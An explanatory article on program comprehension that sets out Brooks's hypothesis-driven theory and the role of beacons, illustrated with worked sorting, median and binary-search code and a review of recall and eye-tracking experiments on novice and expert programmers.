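# Top-down program comprehension and the role of beacons in reading code

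## What it means to understand a program

Program comprehension means working out what a program does and how, using its text and any accompanying information, such as a manual or a colleague's remark. Researchers have run experiments on it since the 1970s, mostly by giving people short programs and testing their understanding. Ruven Brooks, whose 1983 theory still shapes the field, proposed that programmers guess what a program is for and then search the text for telltale features, which he called beacons, that confirm the guess.

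The idea is easiest to see on a small piece of code. Below is a function, a named part of a program that takes an input and hands back a result, in the language Python:

```
def f(a):
    n = len(a)
    for i in range(n):
        for j in range(n - 1 - i):
            if a[j] > a[j + 1]:
                t = a[j]
                a[j] = a[j + 1]
                a[j + 1] = t
    return a
```

The input `a` is a list of numbers, `n` is its length, and `a[j]` is the number at position `j`, counting from zero. Each `for` starts a loop that repeats the indented lines beneath it, and one loop is inside another. The three lines under the `if` swap two neighbouring numbers by setting one aside, copying the other into its place, and putting the first where the other was.

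An experienced programmer who sees two nested loops, with a comparison and a swap of two elements inside them, will probably conclude within a few seconds that the code sorts. They can infer this from the structure alone, without tracing any values through the code.

A beginner has no such pattern in memory and traces the code from the top. Suppose the list is 3, 1, 2. The code compares 3 with 1 and swaps them, giving 1, 3, 2. It then compares 3 with 2 and swaps them, giving 1, 2, 3. On the second pass of the outer loop, it compares 1 with 2 and leaves them alone. On the third pass there is nothing left to compare, and the function returns 1, 2, 3. The beginner now knows what the function did to this list but still has to infer what it does to every list.

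### The basic terms

Everything on those nine lines is program text. The names `f`, `a`, `n`, `i`, `j` and `t` are identifiers, which the programmer chose, and these don't indicate what the function does. A comment is a note for human readers that the computer skips. The function has none, but a reader would understand its purpose at once from a comment such as `# put the numbers in ascending order`. Control flow is the order in which the computer carries out the statements, which differs from their order on the page. For a list of ten numbers, the computer makes the comparison on the fifth line 45 times.

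"This sorts" is a hypothesis, a tentative claim about what a program or some part of it does. It might be wrong, so a careful reader goes back to check that the inner loop reaches the end of the list and that the comparison puts small numbers first. Top-down comprehension is reading that starts from a guess about purpose and looks for code that confirms it.

In bottom-up comprehension, the reader works out single statements and groups them into larger units, which Siegmund, in *Program Comprehension*, calls chunks, the usual term in the field. In the function above, the three lines under the `if` become "swap". The swap and the comparison together become "put two neighbours in order". The inner loop becomes "carry the largest remaining number to the end", and the whole becomes "sort", the same word a top-down reader reaches. According to Siegmund, programmers read top-down when they know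 the kind of program in front of them, because it is quicker, and start from single statements when they do not.

A beacon is a feature of the code that typically signals a particular structure or operation. The standard example is a swap inside a loop. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, by von Mayrhauser and Vans, also uses this example and adds that the procedure name Sort can be a beacon too. In the nine lines above, the swap prompts the reader to guess that the code sorts. If a colleague had said "here is the sorting routine", the reader would have started with that guess, and the swap would have confirmed it.

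The word "typically" matters in that definition because the same feature can appear in code that does different things. Code that sorts a list swaps elements, but so does code that reverses or shuffles one. In *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, a summary of Brooks's theory among others, Tiemens (1989) describes the beacon for sorting as a pair of loops around code that compares two values and interchanges them. A swap by itself could also point to an undo operation, according to Tiemens. Beacons vary in strength, and a reader who relies on one may be wrong about what the code does.

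### Why people need to read code

Few people read code for its own sake. Von Mayrhauser and Vans divide software maintenance into adapting a system to new requirements, improving it and repairing its faults, and they list understanding the system as the first step in each. Even in the toy function, a programmer responding to a complaint that the numbers come out in the wrong order has to know that the `>` on the fifth line determines the order.

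This reading takes up much of developers' working time. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, a field study published in 2018, Xia, Bao and colleagues logged 3,148 working hours of computer activity by 78 professional developers at two companies in China. On average, the developers spent about 58 percent of their time on comprehension, and senior developers spent a smaller share than juniors. The figure depends on rules for sorting mouse movements and open windows into categories, so the second digit is unreliable. The study also predates coding agents, the AI systems that write and edit code on request.

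Coding agents have made reading code more important, because people now review a lot of code that no person wrote. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 5,027 Python files from three agents and graded the language constructs in them on a six-level scale. Over 90 percent fell into the two lowest levels. Code made of such simple constructs can still be hard to understand. The sorting function above also consists of simple parts, and a reader who knows every one of them may not see what they do together.

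Developers who work with agents describe teams that knowingly accept working code their members cannot yet explain or safely change. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for what builds up as a result. Some of those teams also have the agent make repairs and rely on tests to catch mistakes.

In an experiment reported in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished the game faster and more accurately, but did much worse on later questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did worse on three of the four kinds of question.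 The exception was questions about how the site would behave if a given snippet changed, which are arguably the closest to real maintenance, so the damage may be narrower than the overall gap suggests. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, though a stronger one would give its users even less reason to write any code themselves.

### How researchers measure understanding

*Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) defines comprehension as both the act of inferring what code means and the degree to which a person succeeds. By that definition, the two readers above each understand the sorting function to some degree. The beginner can predict the output for a given input. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) classes this as interpretation, because a person can do it one instruction at a time, and reserves the word "comprehension"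 for being able to explain in abstract terms what the code is for. The experienced reader can give that explanation but may not have noticed whether the function sorts the list in ascending or descending order.

Researchers cannot measure understanding directly, so they infer it from how people perform on a task. Studies commonly use five kinds of evidence.

One test of understanding is recall, in which the experimenter shows people a program, takes it away and asks them to write it down. The idea comes from chess, where experts easily memorize meaningful positions but do poorly with pieces placed at random, so good memory suggests that the person saw the meaning. But people can understand a program without remembering it word for word. Python allows a swap on a single line, so a reader who wrote the sorting function back that way would get three lines "wrong" despite understanding it perfectly.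 Feitelson adds that the task is very different from anything programmers do at work.

Asking people to state the program's function is more direct, but they may answer by recognizing a program they have seen before. Feitelson warns that a well-known sorting algorithm may only test how well somebody knows the standard textbook examples. The nine lines above have this problem because they are bubble sort, a textbook algorithm that an expert may name on sight from memory alone.

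Response time is easy to collect and popular, appearing 50 times in the tally of measures in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026). But people can answer quickly and be wrong. Feitelson describes an experiment with small variations on an ordinary loop. People took slightly longer to understand loops that counted down, while they made more errors on loops that started or stopped in an unusual place. Feitelson interprets time as a reflection of difficulty and errors as a reflection of surprise. If so, measuring time alone would miss the mistakes of readers who saw what they expected to see.

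Eye tracking can show how people come to understand a program, as well as how much they understand. A camera-based tracker records where on the screen a person looks and for how long, which can reveal differences that a quiz misses. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) compared ways of displaying code. Participants scored near the maximum with every display, and only the eye-tracking data showed differences in effort. To infer thought from gaze, however, researchers have to assume that people look at a word for as long as they are thinking about it, as *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) explains.

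The order in which people read code also depends on its layout. Busjahn, Bednarik and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 14 beginners and six professionals in *Eye Movements in Code Reading*. About 70 percent of the beginners' eye movements over code followed the normal reading direction, compared with 60 percent of the professionals'. That gap is much smaller than the story of the two readers suggests, and the professionals were mostly reading different, harder programs. Peitek, Siegmund and Apel later gave novices and intermediate programmers the same snippets in *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?*. Experience changed the reading order, but the layout of the code changed it more.

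In thinking aloud, people talk through what they are doing and the researcher transcribes it. This is the only one of the five methods that records a hypothesis in the reader's own words. Siegmund cites a study in which programmers voiced hypotheses when they knew the program's subject area and drew inferences when they did not. But talking to an audience may change how people read. Xia and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier field study, in which developers had to comment on their work while several researchers watched.

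Wyrich reports that the few studies to compare common measures of understanding overwhelmingly found no correlation between them. In *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022), Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner survey 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019 and observe that "understanding" often has no definition beyond whatever the task measured. According to *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023), the choice of measure is among the three threats to validity that experimenters report most often. So when an experiment shows that experts remember certain lines better than others, the result is evidence about memory, and a conclusion about understanding requires a second kind of evidence.

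### Trained neural networks

The same question is harder to answer for a neural network. The code that runs one is short and readable. It multiplies incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes them on, layer after layer. But what the network does depends almost entirely on the stored numbers, of which a large language model has billions. An automatic procedure called training, not a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them in small steps so that the network's outputs fit its examples better. The numbers have no informative names or comments. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained network by its internal computations, working out which parts carry which information and how they combine to produce an answer. A researcher studying such a network is in roughly the position of someone reading the sorting function with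 its useless names, but at a much larger scale. The researcher would like to know whether anything in the network can serve as a cue the way the swap does.

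## How Brooks's model works, from first guess to confirmed explanation

Beacons originated in Fickas and Brooks's (1979) *Recognition in a Program Understanding System*, which proposed an AI system for reading programs. The system starts with a high-level plan of what some code does and breaks it into smaller and smaller pieces until it can match a piece against actual lines. Beacons, which come from a set of templates for common program functions, help guide the matching. Because working down from a plan can fail, the design also includes fallback mechanisms.

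Brooks's earlier theory, in *Towards a theory of the cognitive processes in computer programming*, divides writing a program into understanding the problem, finding a method and coding it, but includes an explicit model only for coding. Brooks (1978), in *Using a Behavioral Theory of Program Comprehension in Software Engineering*, turned from writing programs to understanding them, and Brooks (1982), in *A theoretical analysis of the role of documentation in the comprehension*, considered what manuals and other documents contribute. Brooks (1983), in *Towards a theory of the comprehension of computer programs*, presented the full theory of how people understand programs. According to Tiemens, it grew out of research on how people solve physics and thermodynamics problems and how they play chess.

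Fickas and Brooks give their system the plan, but a person who opens an unfamiliar file has to come up with one. A theory of human readers therefore has to explain where the first guess comes from.

### What the reader is trying to rebuild

Brooks assumes that a programmer builds mappings from a problem to code, through one or more intermediate stages, and that a reader understands the code by rebuilding some or all of those mappings. He also assumes that expectations drive the rebuilding, so the reader guesses at a mapping first and then looks for evidence to support it.

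Brooks calls these stages domains, each a body of objects and operations. Von Mayrhauser and Vans illustrate them with a program that keeps a company's stock at the right level. The programmer starts with physical goods, which have a size, a cost and a quantity. The cost includes storage as well as the purchase price, and working out the storage share takes some accounting. The accounting rule becomes a formula, which then becomes a line of code. The example involves at least four domains: inventories, accounting, mathematics and the programming language.

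In Brooks's model, knowing a domain means knowing what objects it contains, what one can do with them and in what order. A reader also has to know the mappings, which are the correspondences between objects in one domain and objects in the next.

Most of this knowledge is missing from the finished code. Someone who reads `total = price + 0.12 * price` can see the arithmetic but not that the 12 percent pays for a warehouse. The programmer knew this, and the reader has to work it out again. How much the reader needs to work out depends on the task, which is why the second premise allows for rebuilding only part of the mappings.

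The premise about expectation is the most contentious. Von Mayrhauser and Vans take Brooks to mean that only hypotheses drive comprehension. On that reading, people start by proposing a link between two domains, rather than by gathering facts about a program and then interpreting them. Tiemens's example of such a proposal is "this program produces invoices". Everything people do next is meant to refine, confirm or replace the proposal.

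### A first guess and what follows from it

Suppose a programmer inherits a file called `sensor_median.py` from a colleague who has left. The numbers on the left are only there for reference.

```
 1  import sys
 2  readings = []
 3  for row in open(sys.argv[1]):
 4      time, value = row.split(",")
 5      readings.append(float(value))
 6  readings = [r for r in readings if r != -999]
 7  readings.sort()
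 8  n = len(readings)
 9  mid = n // 2
10  if n % 2 == 1:
11      result = readings[mid]
12  else:
13      result = (readings[mid - 1] + readings[mid]) / 2
14  print(result)
```

The program reads a text file in which each row holds a time and a temperature in degrees Celsius, for example `08:00,21.4`. Lines 1 and 3 open the file whose name the user typed and go through it row by row. Line 4 splits a row at the comma, and line 5 turns the second half into a number and adds it to a list. Line 6 makes a new list without any -999 values. Line 7 sorts the list in ascending order. `n // 2` is half of `n`, rounded down, and line 10 checks whether `n` is odd. The median of a set of numbers is the middle one when they are sorted, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of them.

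So far, the programmer in this story knows only the name of the file. According to Tiemens, readers form the primary hypothesis as soon as they have any information about a program's purpose, and hearing its name is usually enough. Here, before reading any code, the programmer's primary hypothesis is that the program reports the median of the sensor readings in a file. As a first guess, it is necessarily broad and vague.

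No line of the program looks like "the median of the sensor readings", so the programmer can't check the guess directly. Instead they ask what a program would have to do if the guess were true. It would need to get the readings from somewhere, find the middle one and show it to somebody. Each of these narrower guesses is a subsidiary hypothesis, and some of them lead to narrower guesses still. The result is a tree:

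```
Reports the median of the sensor readings in a file
 |
 +-- Gets the readings out of the file
 |     +-- Goes through the file row by row
 |     +-- Turns each row into a number and stores it
 |
 +-- Finds the middle reading
 |     +-- Puts the readings in order
 |     +-- Picks the middle one, or averages the middle two
 |
 +-- Shows the answer
```

These predictions all come from the programmer's own knowledge. Somebody who knows what a median is can predict that the program has to sort the readings, and somebody who has written such a program before will expect it to handle odd and even counts separately. A less experienced reader would produce a tree with fewer hypotheses from the same file name.

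In Tiemens's account, the cascade runs depth-first, so the reader follows one branch to the bottom before starting another. Which branch they choose depends on why they are reading the program, or simply on taste. Von Mayrhauser and Vans, by contrast, report that experts tend to form a breadth-first view, sketching all the main branches before going deep into any of them. The order hardly matters in a fourteen-line program, but in a system with thousands of files, a reader who goes depth-first down the wrong branch could lose a day.

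### Checking the guesses against the code

A branch stops growing when its lowest hypothesis is specific enough to check, which for Brooks means that it concerns operations that leave visible traces in the text. "Finds the middle reading" is slightly too general, because programmers can do that in several ways that look nothing alike. "Puts the readings in order" is specific enough, at least in Python, where programmers usually do it with something that has the word `sort` in it. In a language without a built-in sort, the reader would have to look for a pair of loops and a swap.

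Our programmer starts with the first branch and scans the code for signs that it goes through a file. They find the sign they were hoping for on line 3, where `open` appears at the top of a loop. But while scanning, they also notice the conspicuous `readings.sort()` on line 7.

Brooks's model allows for this. Tiemens describes readers as scanning both for beacons that bear on the current hypothesis and for unusually strong ones that may be unrelated to it. A beacon is strong if it almost always goes with one particular structure or operation. The call to `sort` is about as strong as a beacon can be, while the division by 2 on line 13 is weak because people divide by two for many reasons. Readers remember a strong beacon even if they have no use for it yet, which saves them a second search. Remembering the call to `sort` also makes them more likely to form a hypothesis about sorting later.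 In this case the programmer was going to do that anyway, so half the work is already done when they reach the second branch.

Once they are satisfied with a hypothesis, they bind it to the code. Binding means marking particular lines as explained, and the reader can then ignore those lines and go back to some hypothesis that is still open. After working through the whole tree, the programmer has these bindings:

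| Hypothesis | Beacon | Lines explained |
|---|---|---|
| Goes through the file row by row | `open` at the top of a loop | 1, 3 |
| Turns each row into a number and stores it | `float` and `append` together | 2, 4, 5 |
| Puts the readings in order | `sort` | 7 |
| Picks the middle one, or averages the middle two | a test for an odd count, with positions at half the length | 8 to 13 |
| Shows the answer | `print` | 14 |

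In Brooks's theory, the first hypothesis often comes from the program's name alone, and beacons serve mainly to confirm what the reader already expects. O'Brien (2003), in *Software Comprehension*, makes this point against one group of researchers who took Brooks to be describing a bottom-up process, in which beacons in the code give rise to the first hypothesis. Recognizing the bubble sort from its swap alone is therefore not a typical case of the process Brooks had in mind. Beacons can still suggest new subsidiary hypotheses along the way, as an early glimpse of line 7 might.

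### The line that doesn't fit

Line 6 does not appear in the table. Every hypothesis in the tree has matching lines of code, but "reports the median of the sensor readings" gives a reader no reason to expect the program to throw some of the readings away.

According to Tiemens, a reader whose hypothesis leaves some code unexplained can either change the bindings or adopt a different hypothesis. Changing the bindings is less work. The programmer could decide that line 6 belongs with lines 1 to 5 as part of preparing the data, which would give every line an explanation of sorts. Tiemens thinks readers will usually keep trying to fit the code to the hypothesis they have, because they can rarely think of many others that would explain the same behaviour.

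The alternative is to take the number seriously. No thermometer has ever measured -999 degrees Celsius, which is far below absolute zero. Someone who has worked with measuring instruments will probably recognize it as the sort of impossible value that a device writes down when a measurement fails. So the programmer adds a hypothesis, and the one at the top has to change as well:

```
Reports the median of the successful sensor readings in a file
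 |
 +-- Gets the readings out of the file      lines 1 to 5
 +-- Drops the failed readings              line 6
 +-- Finds the middle reading               lines 7 to 13
 +-- Shows the answer                       line 14
```

The two versions of the primary hypothesis predict different outputs. Suppose the file contains the readings 21.4, 21.6, -999, 21.5 and -999. If the program took the median of all five, the two failures would sort first and it would print 21.4. It actually drops the failures and prints 21.5. A tenth of a degree is easy to overlook, so the programmer could run the program on a file like this and still believe the wrong explanation. If three of the five readings were failures, the first version would predict -999 and the mistake would be obvious.

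Nothing in the code confirms that -999 stands for a failed measurement. The programmer has to check the sensor's manual or the data file, where a row reading `03:00,-999` between two ordinary temperatures would be fairly convincing evidence. This still fits Brooks's model because, as von Mayrhauser and Vans explain, readers can match a hypothesis to a related document as well as to code.

O'Brien lists two other ways a hypothesis can fail. One is that the reader can't find any code for it. The name `sensor_median.py` could easily have led the programmer to expect a separate median for each of several sensors. They would then have looked for a step that groups the readings by sensor and found none. The rows don't even identify the sensor they came from.

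The remaining kind of failure occurs when the programmer assigns the same code to two different hypotheses. If the programmer had treated the odd and even cases as separate hypotheses, lines 8 to 10 would have belonged to both. Merging the two, as in the table above, easily fixes this.

In Brooks's model, a reader completely understands a program when they have the right primary and subsidiary hypotheses and have bound all of the code to them completely and uniquely. Requiring uniqueness seems too strict. Suppose the program had a fifteenth line that printed `readings[0]`, the lowest reading. The sort on line 7 would then serve two purposes, and a reader who noticed this would understand the program better than one who assigned the sort to the median alone.

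The standard is too lax in another respect, because a programmer can know what every line is for without knowing what the program will do. If every measurement in the file failed, line 6 leaves an empty list. The count is zero, which isn't odd, so the program goes to line 13, tries to read an item from the empty list, and crashes. A programmer with a flawless tree of hypotheses could still be surprised by this.

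### Why some programs are harder to understand than others

Brooks wanted the theory to explain four sources of variation in how hard a program is to understand: what the program computes, how it was written, why someone is reading it, and who is reading it. Tiemens discusses all four, and the model offers a reasonably specific explanation for each.

Understanding a nuclear physics program takes more complicated high-level hypotheses than understanding an invoicing program, and there may be more intermediate domains between the problem and the code. Tiemens adds that documentation tends to be thinnest for these intermediate domains. For the sensor program, it is easy to find books on medians and on Python, but the convention that -999 means "no reading" is probably deep in the device's manual, if it was written down at all.

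The text of a program affects how easily a reader can find beacons and bind hypotheses to lines. Binding is easier when the relevant lines are consecutive than when they are scattered around the program. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, warn that maintainers can misunderstand a program when they rely on purely local clues. A longer version of the sensor program, for example, might replace faulty measurements with -999 in one place and remove them two hundred lines later. Someone who saw only the second step would have the same puzzle as our programmer, even though the answer was in the same file.

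The programming language also matters here. Tiemens gives the example of a variable called `PI`. In Pascal, a programmer can declare it as a constant, and a reader who sees the declaration knows that its value will not change. In COBOL, the reader has to check that no later line changes it. Python has the same problem, and the sensor program shows how it can mislead readers. The name `readings` refers to all the readings on line 5 but only to the successful ones from line 6 onwards. If the author had called the second list `valid_readings`, the leftover line would have been self-explanatory.

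The reader's purpose determines which branches of the tree they develop. Tiemens points out that someone fixing the format of the output may leave all the hypotheses about input and calculation unexplored. A programmer asked only to round the sensor program's answer to one decimal place would go straight to line 14. They would do the job properly without finding out about the failed readings, which would be a sensible use of their time. Two people can therefore both "understand" a program, in the everyday sense, while holding very different trees.

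A reader's knowledge of the problem improves the hypotheses at the top of the tree, while knowledge of programming improves the search for beacons and the binding at the bottom. A meteorologist who barely knows Python might guess the meaning of -999 immediately and then struggle with the brackets on line 6. An experienced programmer who has never dealt with instruments would have the opposite problem. The model therefore predicts two different kinds of mistake, which is more useful than just observing that experts do better.

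Lakhotia (1993), in *Analysis of experiences with modifying computer programs*, looked back on modifying large programs written by other people and concluded that Brooks's cycle of making, testing and refining hypotheses fitted the experience. Lakhotia also thought the cycle explained why students performed differently on such work. This is one person's recollection, and someone who knows the theory may well remember their own reading in its terms. But the account concerns large, real programs, which are rare in the experimental literature.

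### What the theory leaves vague

O'Brien notes that Brooks never formally tested the theory. Other researchers later found support for parts of it, beginning with Susan Wiedenbeck's experiments on which lines programmers recall. The theory as a whole is difficult to test because several of its parts are not precisely specified.

Tiemens says only that a beacon goes with a structure or operation with some degree of confidence or probability. A natural way to measure a beacon's strength is to divide how often the feature appears in programs that have the structure by how often it appears in programs that don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a call to `sort` appears in 90 percent of programs that compute a median and in 10 percent of other programs. The ratio is 9, so a reader who first thought the program was as likely as not to compute a median should now consider it nine times as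 likely as the alternative. If a division by 2 appears in 90 percent of median programs and 60 percent of others, the ratio is only 1.5 and the reader learns very little from seeing it.

Even with such figures, the theory would have no threshold for how much evidence is enough, because it leaves that to the reader's satisfaction. Presumably the threshold should depend on how confident the reader was beforehand and how serious a mistake would be. Someone about to delete line 6 should want better evidence than someone just looking around. Stanley Letovsky, in a study that O'Brien summarizes, recognized that hypotheses range from complete guesses to complete conviction, and that the level of certainty affects how readers later revise or discard them. But when Tiemens planned a software tool based on Brooks's model, the tool could suggest which hypothesis to explore next, or how far to backtrack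 after a mistake, only if the user marked each hypothesis with a degree of confidence.

It is also unclear when a reader should give up on a hypothesis. Tiemens imagines someone who knows that a program prints numbers in ascending order, infers that it must sort them, and looks for a sort but doesn't find one. Tiemens expects them to keep the hypothesis anyway, which can be quite reasonable. Suppose they initially thought a sort was 99 times as likely as the alternative, perhaps that the numbers arrive already in order. With the same invented percentages as before, a program that sorts would lack the beacon 10 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would lack it 90 percent of the time. Failing to find the beacon should cut the odds by a factor of nine, from 99 to 1 down to 11 to 1, so a sort is still more likely.

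After a second, independent failure of the same kind, the odds would be close to even, and after a third the reader ought to change their mind. Whether people do so near that point is an empirical question, and the theory has no rule that would settle it. Von Mayrhauser and Vans report that experts discard questionable hypotheses much faster than novices do. If so, abandoning a bad guess is a skill, and the model needs an account of how people acquire it. This matters in practice when a beacon is misleading, because the outcome then depends on how soon the reader becomes suspicious.

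The claim that hypotheses drive all comprehension has a different weakness. A beginner reading the sensor program line by line will at some point think "line 9 halves the count". If that thought is a hypothesis, then all reading is hypothesis-driven by definition, and no experiment could count against the theory. If it isn't, Brooks needs another explanation of how the beginner learns from line 9. The theory is more interesting, and much easier to refute, if a hypothesis is something the reader expects before seeing the relevant code.

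O'Brien considers the theory's main limitation to be that readers who don't know the problem domain have nothing to base a first hypothesis on. Suppose the colleague had called the file `f.py`, and the person who inherits it has never heard of a median or a failed sensor. They would have no plan to refine and no reason to look for one beacon over another. They might notice the `sort` on line 7, but they would learn only that the program sorts something. Fickas and Brooks didn't face this difficulty, because their system was given its plan and had other mechanisms to use if the plan failed. A human reader in this position has to start with the individual lines. According to O'Brien, Brooks's theory treats this kind of reading as merely a "degenerative" process, even though later experiments found programmers doing a good deal of it in fields they knew well.

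## Which lines experienced programmers notice

If Brooks is right, a few lines of a program matter much more to an experienced reader than the rest. Researchers have looked for signs of this in what people remember of a program, which lines they pick out when asked, and where they look while reading.

Susan Wiedenbeck ran the first such experiment, described in *Beacons in Computer Program Comprehension* (1986). She let novice and expert programmers study a sorting program briefly, then asked them to write it down from memory. According to Tiemens, the method assumes that the parts people remember well after a short look are important for understanding the program.

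### Remembering a sorting program

The program was a Shellsort, a faster relative of the bubble sort. A Shellsort compares numbers that are far apart in the list before it compares neighbours, so a small number near the end can reach the front in a few moves. Here is a textbook version in Pascal, a popular teaching language at the time, with each `begin` and `end` on its own line, as in Wiedenbeck's program.

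```
 1  begin
 2    gap := n div 2;
 3    while gap > 0 do
 4    begin
 5      for i := gap + 1 to n do
 6      begin
 7        j := i - gap;
 8        while j > 0 do
 9        begin
10          if a[j] > a[j + gap] then
11          begin
12            t := a[j];
13            a[j] := a[j + gap];
14            a[j + gap] := t;
15            j := j - gap
16          end
17          else
18            j := 0
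19        end
20      end;
21      gap := gap div 2
22    end
23  end
```

`begin` and `end` mark where a group of statements starts and stops, much as indentation does in Python. `:=` stores a value, and `div` divides and drops the remainder. For a list of eight numbers, `gap` is first 4, then 2, then 1. In each round the program swaps numbers that are `gap` places apart and in the wrong order, and this swap, on lines 12 to 14, is the beacon.

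Tiemens reports how much of the program each group recalled:

| | Beacon lines | Other lines |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 77% | 47% |
| Novices | 13% | 30% |

Only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. Experts recalled beacon lines better than novices did, and better than they recalled other lines. The second result is more informative because a good memory for code in general can't explain it, since the same people had the same amount of time for both kinds of line.

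McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) note in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers* that experts recall far more code than novices after a brief look, and attribute this partly to better-organized chunks. In Wiedenbeck's experiment, however, experts recalled 47 percent of the ordinary lines and novices 30 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

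The novices' figures show the reverse of the experts' pattern, but that difference was not significant either. Tiemens gives two possible reasons for it. First, lines containing only `begin` or `end` counted as ordinary lines, and anyone who knows a little Pascal can supply some of those without understanding the program. Second, novices seemed to write the program down in order from the top, and many of the beacon lines were deep inside it.

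Either reason would be enough by itself. In the version above, 20 lines lie outside the swap, and ten of them are a `begin` or an `end`. A novice who remembered only the first six lines, or only six of the `begin`s and `end`s, would score 30 percent on the ordinary lines and zero on the swap. The second reason also fits Busjahn and colleagues' eye-tracking study, in which beginners read code in a slightly more linear order than experts. A replication cited by Peitek and colleagues partly confirmed that result.

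A recognition test avoids the problem of order, because the experimenter can ask about any line. *Extended Online Appendix*, a table of studies compiled for a systematic review, describes one by Davies (1994). Participants memorized programs, then saw single lines and said whether each had been in the program. Some lines were focal, meaning more important to the program, and others were not. Davies concluded that experts connect the focal lines to what they already know about how programs work, and that novices have only part of this knowledge. This fits Wiedenbeck's result and doesn't depend on how far down the page participants got.

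### What good recall shows

Shneiderman defended recall as a measure of comprehension and, according to the *Appendix*, so did Schmidt (1986). Schmidt showed people a program one line at a time, recorded how long they spent on each line, and then asked them to write the program down from memory. The experienced programmers were quicker to connect related statements.

But people can also write down a line they barely looked at. An expert who has worked out that a program sorts, perhaps from the nested loops, knows that it probably swaps elements and knows how to write a swap in Pascal. The swap's three lines also form a unit, so an expert who remembers "swap" can reproduce all three. Experts would therefore recall the beacon lines well even if the swap had not helped them recognize the sort.

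This is more plausible given Tiemens's report that experts sometimes remember only the general idea of a program, such as that it was a sort but not that it was a Shellsort. In the version above, the lines that set and halve `gap` distinguish it as a Shellsort. A reader who remembered only that the program sorts could reconstruct the swap from that, but not those lines.

Wiedenbeck's experiment supports the claim that experts organize their memory of a program around what it does, and that the swap is central to that memory. It is weaker evidence that they recognized the program by the swap. To establish that, an experimenter has to change the beacon and see whether understanding changes too, which Wiedenbeck did in experiments published in 1991.

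Other researchers have questioned how much experts have in common. The *Appendix* summarizes a study by Vessey (1987), who asked experts and novices to study a program and then write one that did the same thing. The experts did better, as expected, but Vessey found that programmers organize their knowledge in very different ways. If that is right, experts may not all share a standard list of beacons, and the people included in an average of 77 percent could rely on quite different lines.

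### Three experiments on a binary search

Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) point out another weakness of the earlier work: its beacons came from experts' intuition. Wiedenbeck could test whether people remembered the swap because she had already decided it was a beacon. An experiment of that kind can't find a beacon that nobody has thought of. Each of the three experiments in the 2002 paper instead compared readers' responses to different parts of a binary search program.

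A binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by checking the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating. Crosby and Stelovsky, in *How Do We Read Algorithms?* (1990), showed readers a Pascal version. Without its comments, and with a mistake corrected, its core is this:

```
1  repeat
2    middle := (left + right) div 2;
3    if A[middle] <= x then left := middle + 1;
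4    if A[middle] >= x then right := middle - 1;
5  until left > right;
6  found := left = right + 2;
7  index := middle;
```

Suppose the program is searching for 11 in the list 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20. The middle position, 4, holds 11, so the conditions on lines 3 and 4 are both true. `left` becomes 5, `right` becomes 3, and the loop stops. Line 6 checks whether `left` is exactly two more than `right`, which happens only when both conditions were true at once, and stores the result in `found`. If the program were searching for 12, it would stop with `left` at 5 and `right` at 4, and `found` would be false. The test is clever, but Crosby and Stelovsky say that even experts find it hard to grasp.

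In the first of the 2002 experiments, 45 people with different amounts of experience rated lines of the program. Advanced programmers gave lower ratings than less experienced participants did to two lines that look like part of a binary search, because they knew that other programs contain such lines too.

This makes it hard to identify beacons by counting how many programmers pick each line, but it is what we would expect if a beacon is evidence of what a program does. Line 2 above, for example, finds the middle of a range. A student who has seen such a line only in binary search will be almost certain that the program is a binary search. An experienced programmer has also seen it in merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts the halves and combines them. The more programs people know, the more explanations they can think of for the same line, so experience should weaken some beacons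 while creating others.

The second experiment measured recognition more directly. Thirty people saw lines of code and had to assign each one, under time pressure, to the program it came from. The two experience groups were almost equally accurate, at 66 and 63 percent, but differed in speed. Speed matters for Brooks's theory because a reader scanning a program for beacons has to recognize them quickly. Both groups still got about a third of the answers wrong. A line seems to be fairly poor evidence of what program it belongs to when readers see it without the loop around it or a guess to test it against.

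The third experiment recorded the eye movements of 19 people. It seems to be the one Crosby and Stelovsky described twelve years earlier, since the number of readers, the odd test on line 6 and the categories of text all match. The two publications should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

Ten of the readers were students in their second programming course. The experienced group was eight graduate students and a faculty member with a recent PhD. The readers could look at the program for as long as they liked. Computer science faculty had sorted the text into comments, comparisons, complex statements, simple assignments and keywords such as `begin`, and the software added up how long each person looked at each category.

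The less experienced readers spent 44 percent of their time on the comments, compared with 35 percent for the others, and they looked longer at the comparisons. On the complex statements, the experienced readers made 68 percent more fixations, which are the brief pauses in which the eye takes in text. The difference was greatest on line 6, where all but two of the experienced readers spent a larger share of their time than any of the students.

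Neither group looked much at the keywords. Some of the 30 percent that Wiedenbeck's novices scored may have come from lines consisting of `begin` or `end`. If beginners hardly look at such words, they probably write them down from their knowledge of the language. This connection is only plausible, because the two experiments used different people and programs.

Crosby and colleagues conclude that novices discriminate very little between areas of a program, and that their beacons differ from those of experienced programmers. The eye movements show that the two groups divide their time differently, but the two readers who scanned the page in the most similar order were a novice and an experienced programmer.

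### What a long look means

Crosby and colleagues infer from this that there are two kinds of beacon. Roughly, one kind helps a reader recognize a program quickly, and the other holds information the reader needs to understand how the program works. In the binary search above, the halving on line 2 together with the two comparisons would be an example of the first kind, and line 6 would be an example of the second. An experienced reader can know that the program is a binary search and still have to study line 6 to find out how it reports success.

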